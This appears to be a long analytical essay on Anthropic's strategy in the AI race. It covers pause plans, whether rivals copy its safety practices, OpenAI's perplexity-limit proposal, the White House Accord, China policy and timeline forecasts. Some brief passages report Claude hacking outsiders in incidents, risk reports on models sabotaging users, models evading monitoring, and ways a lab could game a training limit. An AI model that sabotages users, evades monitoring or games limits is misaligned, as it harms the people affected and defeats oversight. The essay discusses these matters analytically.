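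These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. If only Anthropic waits and a rival is a week behind, the world gains about a week at most, and Anthropic loses its lead. Accepting even a small risk of losing its lead is meaningful, but Anthropic has so far done so only for weeks at a time.

### Calvin and Amodei compare lists

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate known for investigating AI companies, criticized Anthropic's record in October 2026, after the company's draft bill leaked. Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's nine charges and Amodei's reply.

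Four of the charges are about speed. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, uses Claude to lead 26% of its AI development tasks, and spends heavily on speeding up AI research. Two more are about its rules: version 3 of the RSP, and a separate compliance framework that contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. The remaining three are about what it tells the government and the public. It wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best explained by a misconfigured test and weren't evidence of misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. It also commented that "you can't do safety from second place" and circulated the draft bill.

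Amodei replied at length and without hostility. He called the first four ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace, and defended the changes to the rules as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the other three better. He then listed decisions from the past year that had cost the company money. These included support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety, when regulation was politically risky. He also listed strict filters against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos, the clash with the Pentagon, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

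Amodei's best point is that these decisions were expensive. It is hard to believe that a company indifferent to safety would have made all of them, though he admits that one can find a selfish motive for any one of them. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks Anthropic had to make several of the decisions for other legitimate reasons.

Calvin's best point combines the charges about speed with those about rules. Anthropic is using AI to speed up AI research inside the company, where its compliance framework has no binding rules. Amodei correctly answers that this is ordinary business, but critics are worried about the ordinary business of a frontier lab.

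The two lists also cover different things. In most of Amodei's examples, Anthropic lost revenue or political goodwill. Hardly any let a rival get ahead in research, and one of them, controls on selling chips to China, helps Anthropic stay ahead of Chinese companies. Calvin's examples mostly show a company protecting its position. Both men could be right if Anthropic will readily give up money for safety but is very reluctant to give up its place at the frontier. In his November essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has also sometimes given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but apart from Mythos, the public record contains few clear examples.

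### Burning the lead

The bet matters most if Anthropic follows the plan that CA23 attributes to it, which is to pause and use its lead for safety work. People in the field call this "burning the lead." The longer the lead, the more safety work Anthropic could do before its rivals caught up.

Suppose a lab has 2,000 technical staff, of whom 200 normally work on safety. When the pause starts, the other 1,800 switch to safety and need two weeks to become useful. Suppose also that it takes six weeks to train a model in a new way, test it and understand the results.

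| | One-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work at the normal rate | 200 person-months | 1,200 person-months |
| Safety work with everyone switched | 1,100 person-months | 11,100 person-months |
| Time this would normally take | 5.5 months | 4.6 years |
| Six-week experiments, one after another | 0 | 4 |

The last row matters most because, although a lab can run many experiments at once, if its first safety method fails, it has to learn why before it can design a better one. In a month, it can't finish one attempt, but it can check work it has already done, fix known problems and perhaps warn the world. In six months, it has time for a fourth attempt if the first three fail.

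Millions of AI agents would enormously increase the hours of work done and might shorten the experiments. But the lab would then rely on models it had paused because it didn't trust them.

The lead can also run out early, because it depends on how fast the rival moves. If the rival speeds up by half after hearing of the pause, a six-month lead shrinks to four months, which leaves time for only two full experiments. Shareholders would be impatient as well. In one online scenario, Anthropic loses perhaps $2 billion in market value for each day of such a pause, or about $360 billion over six months, roughly a third of what the company is worth. People under that much pressure would be tempted to accept the easiest fix that made the warning signs go away.

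Anthropic has written part of this plan into its rules. Under the current RSP, it will delay development if it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

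That leaves out the case that worries people most, in which a careless rival is close behind. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The threshold is also very high. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test isn't met if progress merely keeps its usual pace, even if it would be far slower without AI's help. By the time the rule applies, recursive self-improvement may already have begun, and leads could be disappearing quickly.

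CA23 forecasts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead time that it could give up for safety. This is consistent with what happened in November, when OpenAI took about a week to match Anthropic's best public model, although unreleased models could give a company a longer lead than outsiders can see. If the forecast is right, Anthropic could keep every promise in its rules without ever having to pause, because it would never have a clear lead.

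The same critic makes several points in Anthropic's favour, besides its influence on policy and on competitors' safety practices. Making humanity's survival secure is very hard, and Anthropic's plan is one of the very few that anyone has worked out in full. If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the plan might be the best available. Anthropic's models also misbehave less in everyday ways than OpenAI's. And according to CA23, people today aren't especially moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to want power for itself.

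The point about misbehaviour is the most useful to someone deciding whether to work there, because it suggests that the company's safety work gets results. It doesn't show that the same methods will control much stronger models. The point about negligible risk barely supports the plan, since if the risk were negligible, nobody would need a lead that they could give up for safety. The last point is the weakest, because Anthropic's staff are also human, and it gives no reason to expect them to use power better than anyone else.

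A longer pause would probably need other companies to join, because the lead that matters is the one over the fastest developer that keeps going. If OpenAI and Google stopped as well, that developer would probably be Chinese, and in the spring the best Chinese models were six or seven months behind. Anthropic alone may have the lead shown in the left-hand column of the table, while the three companies together might have the lead shown in the right-hand column.

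## Whether rivals copy safety practices or stop cooperating

To pause together, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need similar safety rules and enough trust in one another's promises. Under the "race to the top" argument, Anthropic's example should lead its rivals to adopt similar rules. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's attitude to those rivals damages their trust in one another.

### Who went first

Anthropic introduced some of the practices that leading labs now share, but not all of them.

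| Practice | Who went first | Who followed | How close the copy was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling policy | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Same structure, different rules |
| System card (a report on a new model's risks) | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic, July 2023; Google, often with shorter reports | Fairly close |
| Risk report | Anthropic, October 2025 | Google DeepMind, November 2025 | Partial |
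| Interpretability with sparse autoencoders | Independent researchers and Anthropic, autumn 2023 | Google DeepMind, April 2024; OpenAI, June 2024 | Very close |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Six companies promised audits, September 2026 | Loose |
| Publishing pretraining losses | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, December 2026 | Close |

Anthropic's defenders most often cite scaling policies as an example of rivals copying its safety practices. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, worked much like Anthropic's. OpenAI scored each model on four kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and weapons, and promised not to release a model that still scored above "medium" with its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also listed dangerous levels of capability but was vaguer about what the company would do when a model reached one.

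Dubach objects that similar pressure from regulators could have produced similar policies without any imitation. The dates give him some support. Britain held the first global AI safety summit in November 2023 and asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. By late October OpenAI had told the British government that it was writing one. DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI didn't publish theirs until that month, 17 months after Anthropic published its own.

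But Anthropic's example probably contributed to the government pressure. In October 2023, a month after Anthropic's policy came out, Britain put "responsible capability scaling" first on a list of practices it wanted companies to adopt. Anthropic had shown that a company competing at the frontier would accept such a policy, which probably made it easier for officials to ask the others to do the same. Part of the credit belongs to ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, which promoted the idea and advised Anthropic on its policy.

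The companies' safeguards against biological weapons may be another case of imitation. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic took precautions with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI took similar ones with its ChatGPT agent. Neither company had proof that its model was dangerous. The short gap and very similar reasoning are consistent with imitation. However, OpenAI had been warning since the winter that its models were close to the threshold for such precautions, so both companies may have reached it at about the same time.

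### California's SB 53

California has since made part of the practice compulsory. SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects whistleblowers and requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on the risks of new models, and tell the state about serious incidents.

Anthropic was the first major AI lab to endorse the bill, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The endorsement's effect is hard to judge. It came only days before the final votes, and the bill largely followed advice that Newsom had requested from a group of experts after vetoing a tougher bill, SB 1047, the year before. But the endorsement did give supporters an answer to anyone who claimed that no frontier company could accept such a law.

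Anthropic had been less helpful over SB 1047. It asked for amendments that limited the state's power to act before a disaster, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. On both bills Anthropic was more favourable to regulation than its main competitors, though less so than many of its own employees might have expected. Mowshowitz describes the federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 as a variation on an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, and thinks it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

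The law also makes it harder to test whether there is a race to the top. A company that publishes a safety framework in 2026 may be following Anthropic's example, or it may be complying with California law or similar European Union rules.

### Telling imitation from a shared cause

Interpretability is a better test of whether rivals copy safety practices, because no government required it. Chris Olah did much of the early work at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so Anthropic did not invent interpretability teams. But outsiders can trace how one method, the sparse autoencoder, spread. It is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can recognise, such as one that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic published striking results from a very small model in October 2023. Within eight months, DeepMind had published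 an improved version of the method and OpenAI had applied it to GPT-4.

Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, had previously worked on interpretability at Anthropic, so the practice spread through people as well as papers. Even in this case, Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because independent researchers had published the same basic idea a few weeks earlier. A rival also gives up little by adopting a freely available research method. DeepMind's team reasonably gave the method lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results.

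System cards take time to prepare, and two of Anthropic's rivals, in a hurry to release models, did not publish them first, despite Anthropic's example and a public promise. The practice did not start with Anthropic. Researchers at Google had proposed model cards, short standard descriptions of a model's uses and limits, before Anthropic existed, and OpenAI published a long system card with GPT-4. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others promised the White House that they would publish such reports. Anthropic published a detailed card with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. In March Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card, and in April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

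Risk reports are too new to show much about whether rivals copy safety practices. Anthropic's pilot report assessed the risk that its models would sabotage their users. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, published soon after the pilot, mostly compared test results with the thresholds in its own framework. Such comparisons are useful, but Anthropic also has to make an overall argument about risk that outsiders can challenge.

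The best evidence on whether rivals will copy embedded evaluators is not yet available. Labs have let outsiders test unreleased models since at least early 2023, when ARC Evals tested GPT-4, but Anthropic's embedded evaluators have much wider access. The audits that six companies promised the White House are a looser arrangement, because an auditor may see only the documents a company prepares, while someone working inside the company can notice what those documents omit. A close copy would be a second frontier lab giving outsiders the same access as Anthropic does.

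Several kinds of evidence would help to separate imitation from a shared cause:

- A rival adopts something that no government has asked for, soon after losing recruits who mentioned it. Amodei could name such practices without naming the recruits.
- A rival copies an odd detail of Anthropic's version that nobody would arrive at independently.
- Companies that compete with Anthropic for staff adopt a practice sooner than equally regulated companies that don't.
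- Someone publishes a dated memo in which a rival's managers discuss why they are making the change.

Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread, and thinks capabilities were spreading faster up to May 2026. The difference may be small. OpenAI followed Anthropic's scaling policy with its own after three months, Anthropic's browser agent after three months, and its command-line coding agent after two. But this comparison makes safety practices seem to spread faster than they do, because a company can publish a policy without following it, while customers can easily tell when a coding agent doesn't work.

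### When commitments were loosened

If companies copy one another's restraint, they may also copy the exceptions. Anthropic widened its escape clause about less careful rivals in October 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other companies adopted them. In April, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

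The order in which the companies added these clauses is consistent with imitation, and no government had asked for them. But the companies may have come up with the clauses separately, since each had the same selfish reason to want one, and competition from new rivals such as DeepSeek was making that reason stronger.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone and began to separate what it would do by itself from what it recommended to the whole industry. It may have been following DeepMind, whose framework already treated some of its strictest security measures as recommendations for the industry collectively. At least one rival had therefore moved before Anthropic did, though Anthropic's critics sometimes write as though its retreat gave everyone else permission.

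OpenAI also did not respond to Anthropic's retreat by giving up on pauses. A serious incident led it to delay training in September, more than two months before Anthropic put off its next pretraining run. Because the incident prompted the delay, it reveals little about Anthropic's influence in either direction, but the timing counts against the assumption that a careful leader always sets an example that the others follow.

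### How distrust can block an agreement

An agreement to slow down can fail even when every company would keep it. Suppose a company would gain 10 points if it and its rival both slowed down, lose 15 if it slowed down and the rival secretly carried on, and gain nothing without a deal. It should sign only if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to comply. A company that puts the chance at 50% will refuse, and if the rival would have complied, both miss out on 10 points because the company underestimated its rival.

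Inspection can make up for some of the missing trust. If evaluators working inside the rival would catch a violation early enough to cut the loss from 15 points to 5, the company should sign if it thinks the rival is more than 33% likely to comply. The sceptical company in the example would now accept. Embedded evaluators might do more for safety by making an agreement possible than by finding problems inside Anthropic, provided rivals let them in too.

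Zarkesh objects that some trust is still necessary and that Anthropic has made it scarce. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes the letter's argument that once a company has alienated the people it wants to influence, "it is difficult to lead them by example". Zarkesh also describes having formed a "far too cynical" attitude to Sam Altman while at Anthropic.

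Anthropic and OpenAI were evidently able to cooperate on safety while fighting over business. In the summer of 2025 they tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results, an unusual step for rivals. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing its staff of breaking the terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety testing. Agreeing on how fast to build models is much harder, because the pace affects both safety and business.

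### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

The first serious test came in November 2026, over a measure called perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model that has just finished pretraining predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely next tokens. Labs usually report the logarithm, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, and a lower number is better.

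*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, gives the losses of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expected new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but wrote that he didn't know what they would be.

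Competitors could use the figures to learn how quickly OpenAI was improving and where its progress had come from. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply. He called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why the measure was a poor one, and complained that the company hadn't named a concrete alternative.

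One early objection was that the limit could be unfair to Anthropic. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two equally good models each make a total error of 1,000 units on the same passage, but one splits it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.625. A limit of 0.7 would stop only the second. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI's researchers quickly replied that such adjustments were easy.

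OpenAI had just given its competitors closely guarded information in the hope of an agreement when Amodei, whose company says it wants one, published his essay of November 30. The essay contained a detailed plan for legislation, including limits on pace, but only one sentence about OpenAI's disclosure, and Zarkesh thought that sentence was dismissive.

Four days later, Kaplan (2026) gave Anthropic's substantive answer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and wrote that he was "eager to collaborate" on shared measures. He also set out three drawbacks. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises them with his figures.

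Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores them at 127 and 142.5 on its internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a much lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. A company could also change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents.

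Kaplan wants labs to track three things alongside the loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Zarkesh had warned that such shared tests might be too hard to run, because the ways models fail are getting harder to measure.

People with no stake in Anthropic have made the same criticisms. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a lab could game the limit: a model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They add that labs would keep discovering better training methods during the pause, so capabilities could jump if a company later broke the agreement or someone stole the methods.

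Even so, they support the proposal as it stands if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they think companies could start with an imperfect limit and improve it. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about 52% as fast as the best score overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading labs, which is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, from the recent 14 points a year on the Epoch index to about seven. Kaplan is right that the measure misses a lot, but a policy that halved the speed would still be far stronger than anything Anthropic has done alone.

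The exchange partly supports both sides. Kaplan says he is responding in kind, which makes this the clearest case of imitation in the table, with Anthropic following OpenAI. Anthropic took 12 days to reply, and by then Zarkesh, Mowshowitz and others had criticised its silence, so outside pressure may have helped prompt the reply. The reply also weakens the claim that Anthropic's distrust makes cooperation impossible, though publishing a graph doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. It would be stronger evidence of cooperation if Anthropic accepted a first limit that it considers flawed, as Larsen and colleagues would, instead of waiting for a better set of measures.

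### The White House Accord

At the end of September, Anthropic and its main American competitors signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits six companies to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists the six as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules, though the White House has considered giving it legal force.

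The Accord is weak evidence of a race to the top. Defenders can point out that it came less than three weeks after Amodei publicly committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, but large companies and the White House seldom negotiate such a text that quickly, so talks had probably begun before his commitment. The summer's security incidents had also given everyone a reason to want an agreement, and most of the signatories already had internal controls and some outside testing.

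The Accord is relevant to trust mainly because of who signed it. Anthropic joined a ceremony held by a government it was fighting in court, alongside rivals its leaders had criticised for years. Its poor relations with those rivals did not prevent an agreement when the terms were easy and someone else convened the meeting. The reported terms cover controls and audits but do not limit how fast anyone builds, so the companies risked little by trusting one another. The Accord may become more useful to them later, as Altman has already cited its promise of shared standards as a reason to discuss perplexity.

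Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. If he is right, an agreement among the labs would be a poor substitute for a law, even if their leaders got along well.

### China

Zarkesh calls Anthropic's views on China dogmatic and hawkish, and thinks they have hampered international cooperation. In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued in The Wall Street Journal for tighter controls on chip sales to China. Dubach thinks such campaigning has made Anthropic a participant in great-power competition, which is very different from publishing safety research and hoping that rivals copy it.

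Amodei now wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while keeping the export controls, and he has praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The controls could help negotiations by extending the American lead, which would give the United States more room to slow down. They could also hurt negotiations, because a Chinese official who hears that authoritarian states must never build powerful AI first may conclude that any American offer to slow down is meant to keep China behind.

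Lifland criticises Amodei for saying so little about international coordination in his November essay. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so a purely domestic slowdown would be too short. Unlike Amodei, he would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

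However, there is little sign that Anthropic has determined American policy. Washington first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before Anthropic had a product on the market. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, contrary to what Anthropic had argued for. In October 2026 he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Anthropic was asking for such cooperation at the time, so on this point at least the president was more hawkish than the company.

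## How short timelines change the cost of speeding up the race

Governments that refuse to cooperate today have time to change their minds if superintelligence is fifteen years away, but may not get another chance if it is two years away. Each month lost therefore probably matters more on a short timeline. But the same contribution to AI progress also removes less time from a short timeline than from a long one, so speeding up AI does not necessarily do more harm when little time is left.

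### What a 1% speed-up removes

Suppose a group of researchers makes all remaining AI progress 1% faster. Powerful AI would then arrive about 1.2 months sooner if it is ten years away, or about a week sooner if it is two years away. The speedup removes five times as much time on the ten-year timeline, so the loss is worse on the two-year timeline only if a month near the end is worth more than five times as much as a month now.

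A 1% speed-up removes less time from a short timeline than from a long one, but each month matters more when fewer remain, and that alone could make up the difference. Suppose each doubling of the available time lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, so that going from one year to two helps as much as going from five to ten. An extra month then reduces risk five times as much with two years left as with ten, and the 1% speed-up adds about 0.07 percentage points of risk on either timeline. If extra time loses its value faster than this, speeding up adds more risk when timelines are short.

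However, few people work at a lab for ten years. Someone who stays for two years, and makes progress 1% faster only while there, brings powerful AI forward by about a week on either timeline. The world loses a week with today's relatively weak models on the ten-year timeline, but a week close to the arrival of powerful AI on the two-year one. For this person, the short timeline is worse if late weeks are worth more than early ones. A better training method that labs keep using for years has an effect more like that of someone who stays for ten years, because it keeps saving time after its inventor leaves.

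### How long forecasters think is left

Forecasts shortened sharply in November 2026, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After three months inside Anthropic, METR's staff concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

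Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The report surprised even people who expected fast progress. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported hardly any change in its forecasts. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's findings that AI's help was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They point out that this speedup is a much larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. With the elasticity of 0.4 from the earlier worked example, staff would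 have to be nearly four times as productive to speed up progress that much.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says he changed his mind partly because AI has solved open problems in mathematics. Critics note that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions. Patel replies that labs mostly need persistent work on well-defined problems, such as finding a more efficient training recipe, and that AI is already good at this.

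Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI researchers could keep finding enormously better uses for a fixed stock of chips and data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put this doubt to Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI research to accelerate a great deal once AI can do all of it. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) is closer to Kokotajlo's view. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks forecasts were right to shorten but worries that some people are overreacting. Paul Christiano's forecast, reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is among the most alarming.

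In the table, a "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
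| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but likely by the end of 2028 |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
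| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Most of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They are also less independent than they look, because several of the forecasters shortened their timelines after reading the same METR report.

Forecasts like these can move by more than a year within months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. If someone chooses a job based on a forecast, the forecast will probably change before they leave.

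### Which months are worth most

People in AI safety call the last stretch before dangerous AI "crunch time". One reason to value it highly is that the models researchers need to make safe, or similar ones, already exist by then. Researchers can test for real deception instead of guessing how a future system might deceive. They can also use those models as assistants, which could let them do far more work in a month. Governments are also more likely to be paying attention, as many members of Congress were after Coxon's resignation. One argument in the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo was that if companies pause now, people still won't understand what is at stake.

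Early months are valuable because some kinds of preparation take years. About five years passed between the 2017 experiment with simulated backflips and InstructGPT. California passed a frontier AI safety law only on its second attempt, a year after the first. Universities can't train an experienced security engineer in a few months. Vitalik Buterin describes people who fear that AI could soon destroy the world. Even if it never takes over, they expect it to create problems in cybersecurity, biosecurity and politics that society's infrastructure needs much more time to prepare for.

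*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build new AI capabilities safely from the abilities to judge how risky they are and to hold them back when necessary. Months late in AI development are probably best for learning to build the systems safely. Holding them back depends more on early months, when governments can write laws and work out how to verify an agreement. Without that groundwork, a late month may pass before anyone with authority can use it.

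In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, works out when it is best to delay superintelligence. He counts only the effects on people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure ageing, so delay means more deaths. In the simplest version of the model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with a safe one. Launching it immediately then raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

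Waiting can still be better if safety research is making progress. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years means that about 2.5% of people die each year. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% today, and each year of research cuts it by a tenth. Waiting a year lowers the chance of disaster by four percentage points, but 2.5% of people die in that year and miss a 60% chance of a very long life, a loss of 1.5 points. With these invented numbers, people should wait about seven years, until the chance of disaster has fallen to roughly 20%. The best delay is shorter if safety research is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting gains little.

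Bostrom finds that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A capabilities researcher could cite this as a reason to hurry now, but the plan depends on the pause, and CA23 forecasts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use for it. Someone who also counts future generations would accept longer delays to reduce the risk of extinction, since far more lives would be at stake.

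### Whether capabilities work uses up time that safety needs

Critics of capabilities work argue that each week it saves takes a week away from safety researchers, security teams and lawmakers. Christiano takes this seriously enough to want a pause on better algorithms until alignment and security are ready. He thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

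The usual reply, which Amodei makes about 2023, is that extra weeks with weak models were worth little. If he is right, Anthropic's early employees may have removed time that nobody could have used well. But Amodei considers extra time far more valuable now, so someone who joins a pretraining team today can't rely on this defence. On a two-year timeline, the months that person's work takes off the race already come from the late period, when time is more valuable.

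Another reply is that a few extra weeks won't be enough to solve alignment. Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI speeding up the safety research. If researchers need ten years and have two, an extra week of research changes almost nothing by itself. This weakens the argument against a small speed-up, but it does more to weaken the case for keeping a careful lab in front, because that lab won't know how to align superintelligence either. The extra week might then matter mainly as time to negotiate a much longer slowdown.

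### Whether slowing down stores up a later jump

Some people who worry about AI oppose slowing down now because of hardware overhang. Suppose labs stop training larger models for two years, while the computing power available to them grows 2.5-fold each year. When they resume, they have about six times as much as before and can train a far larger model straight away. The pause delays progress, but two years of it may then arrive in a few months, with less warning and fewer chances to learn from intermediate models.

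The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. At the same rate of growth, labs would have only about 26% more computing power after a three-month pause. The argument is therefore much weaker against the pauses of weeks or months that companies have discussed than against a pause of years.

It also assumes that companies would keep buying chips they couldn't fully use. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that they wouldn't, because AI investment depends on momentum and a pause would probably end the boom. Computing power would then grow only through Moore's law, the slow general improvement in chips. If it doubled every two years, labs would resume after a two-year pause with twice as much computing power as before, instead of six times as much.

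wolajacy is no supporter of a pause, fearing that the boom would be hard to restart and that humanity might never build superintelligence. But a pause can't cause both a long slump in chip investment and a huge stockpile of unused computing power, so opponents have to choose which they expect. Investors who believed the pause would be short might keep building, which would favour the overhang argument.

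If only the careful labs stopped, others would keep using their chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says about a third of new computing power is for OpenAI and Anthropic. Better algorithms can also pile up during a pause if researchers keep looking for them, which gives Christiano a good reason to target algorithms. But overhang hardly matters for one person's decision about whether to take a job, because a lab that loses an applicant gives the chips to someone else and stores up almost nothing.

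How people slow AI down also affects how much time they have later. *Slowing AI*, a post about crunch time, recommends methods that preserve the leading labs' lead. A temporary ban on training runs above a certain size lets the followers catch up, so the leader has less room to slow down when it matters most. Making computing power more expensive slows every lab by a similar amount, and limiting the spread of ideas mainly slows the followers. This is another argument for security jobs, because a security engineer who keeps a training method secret slows the lab's rivals and preserves its lead.

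### Who matters when AI does the research

As AI takes over more of the work, an extra human researcher speeds up a lab less. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, the heaviest tenth of agent users among OpenAI's researchers went from spending about $1,000 a day to over $7,000. A single idea also saves less time when everything else moves faster, so if progress doubles in speed, an advance that would have saved a week saves half a week.

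The people who decide what the AI works on become more important. If a lab's agents do as much work as 20,000 researchers, someone who persuades its leaders to move 1% of those agents to safety adds the equivalent of 200 safety researchers, as many as the whole safety staff in the earlier example of a lab with 2,000 employees. Jurkovic recommends that people inside the labs get more computing power for safety and protect practices that make models easier to monitor, such as keeping their written reasoning readable.

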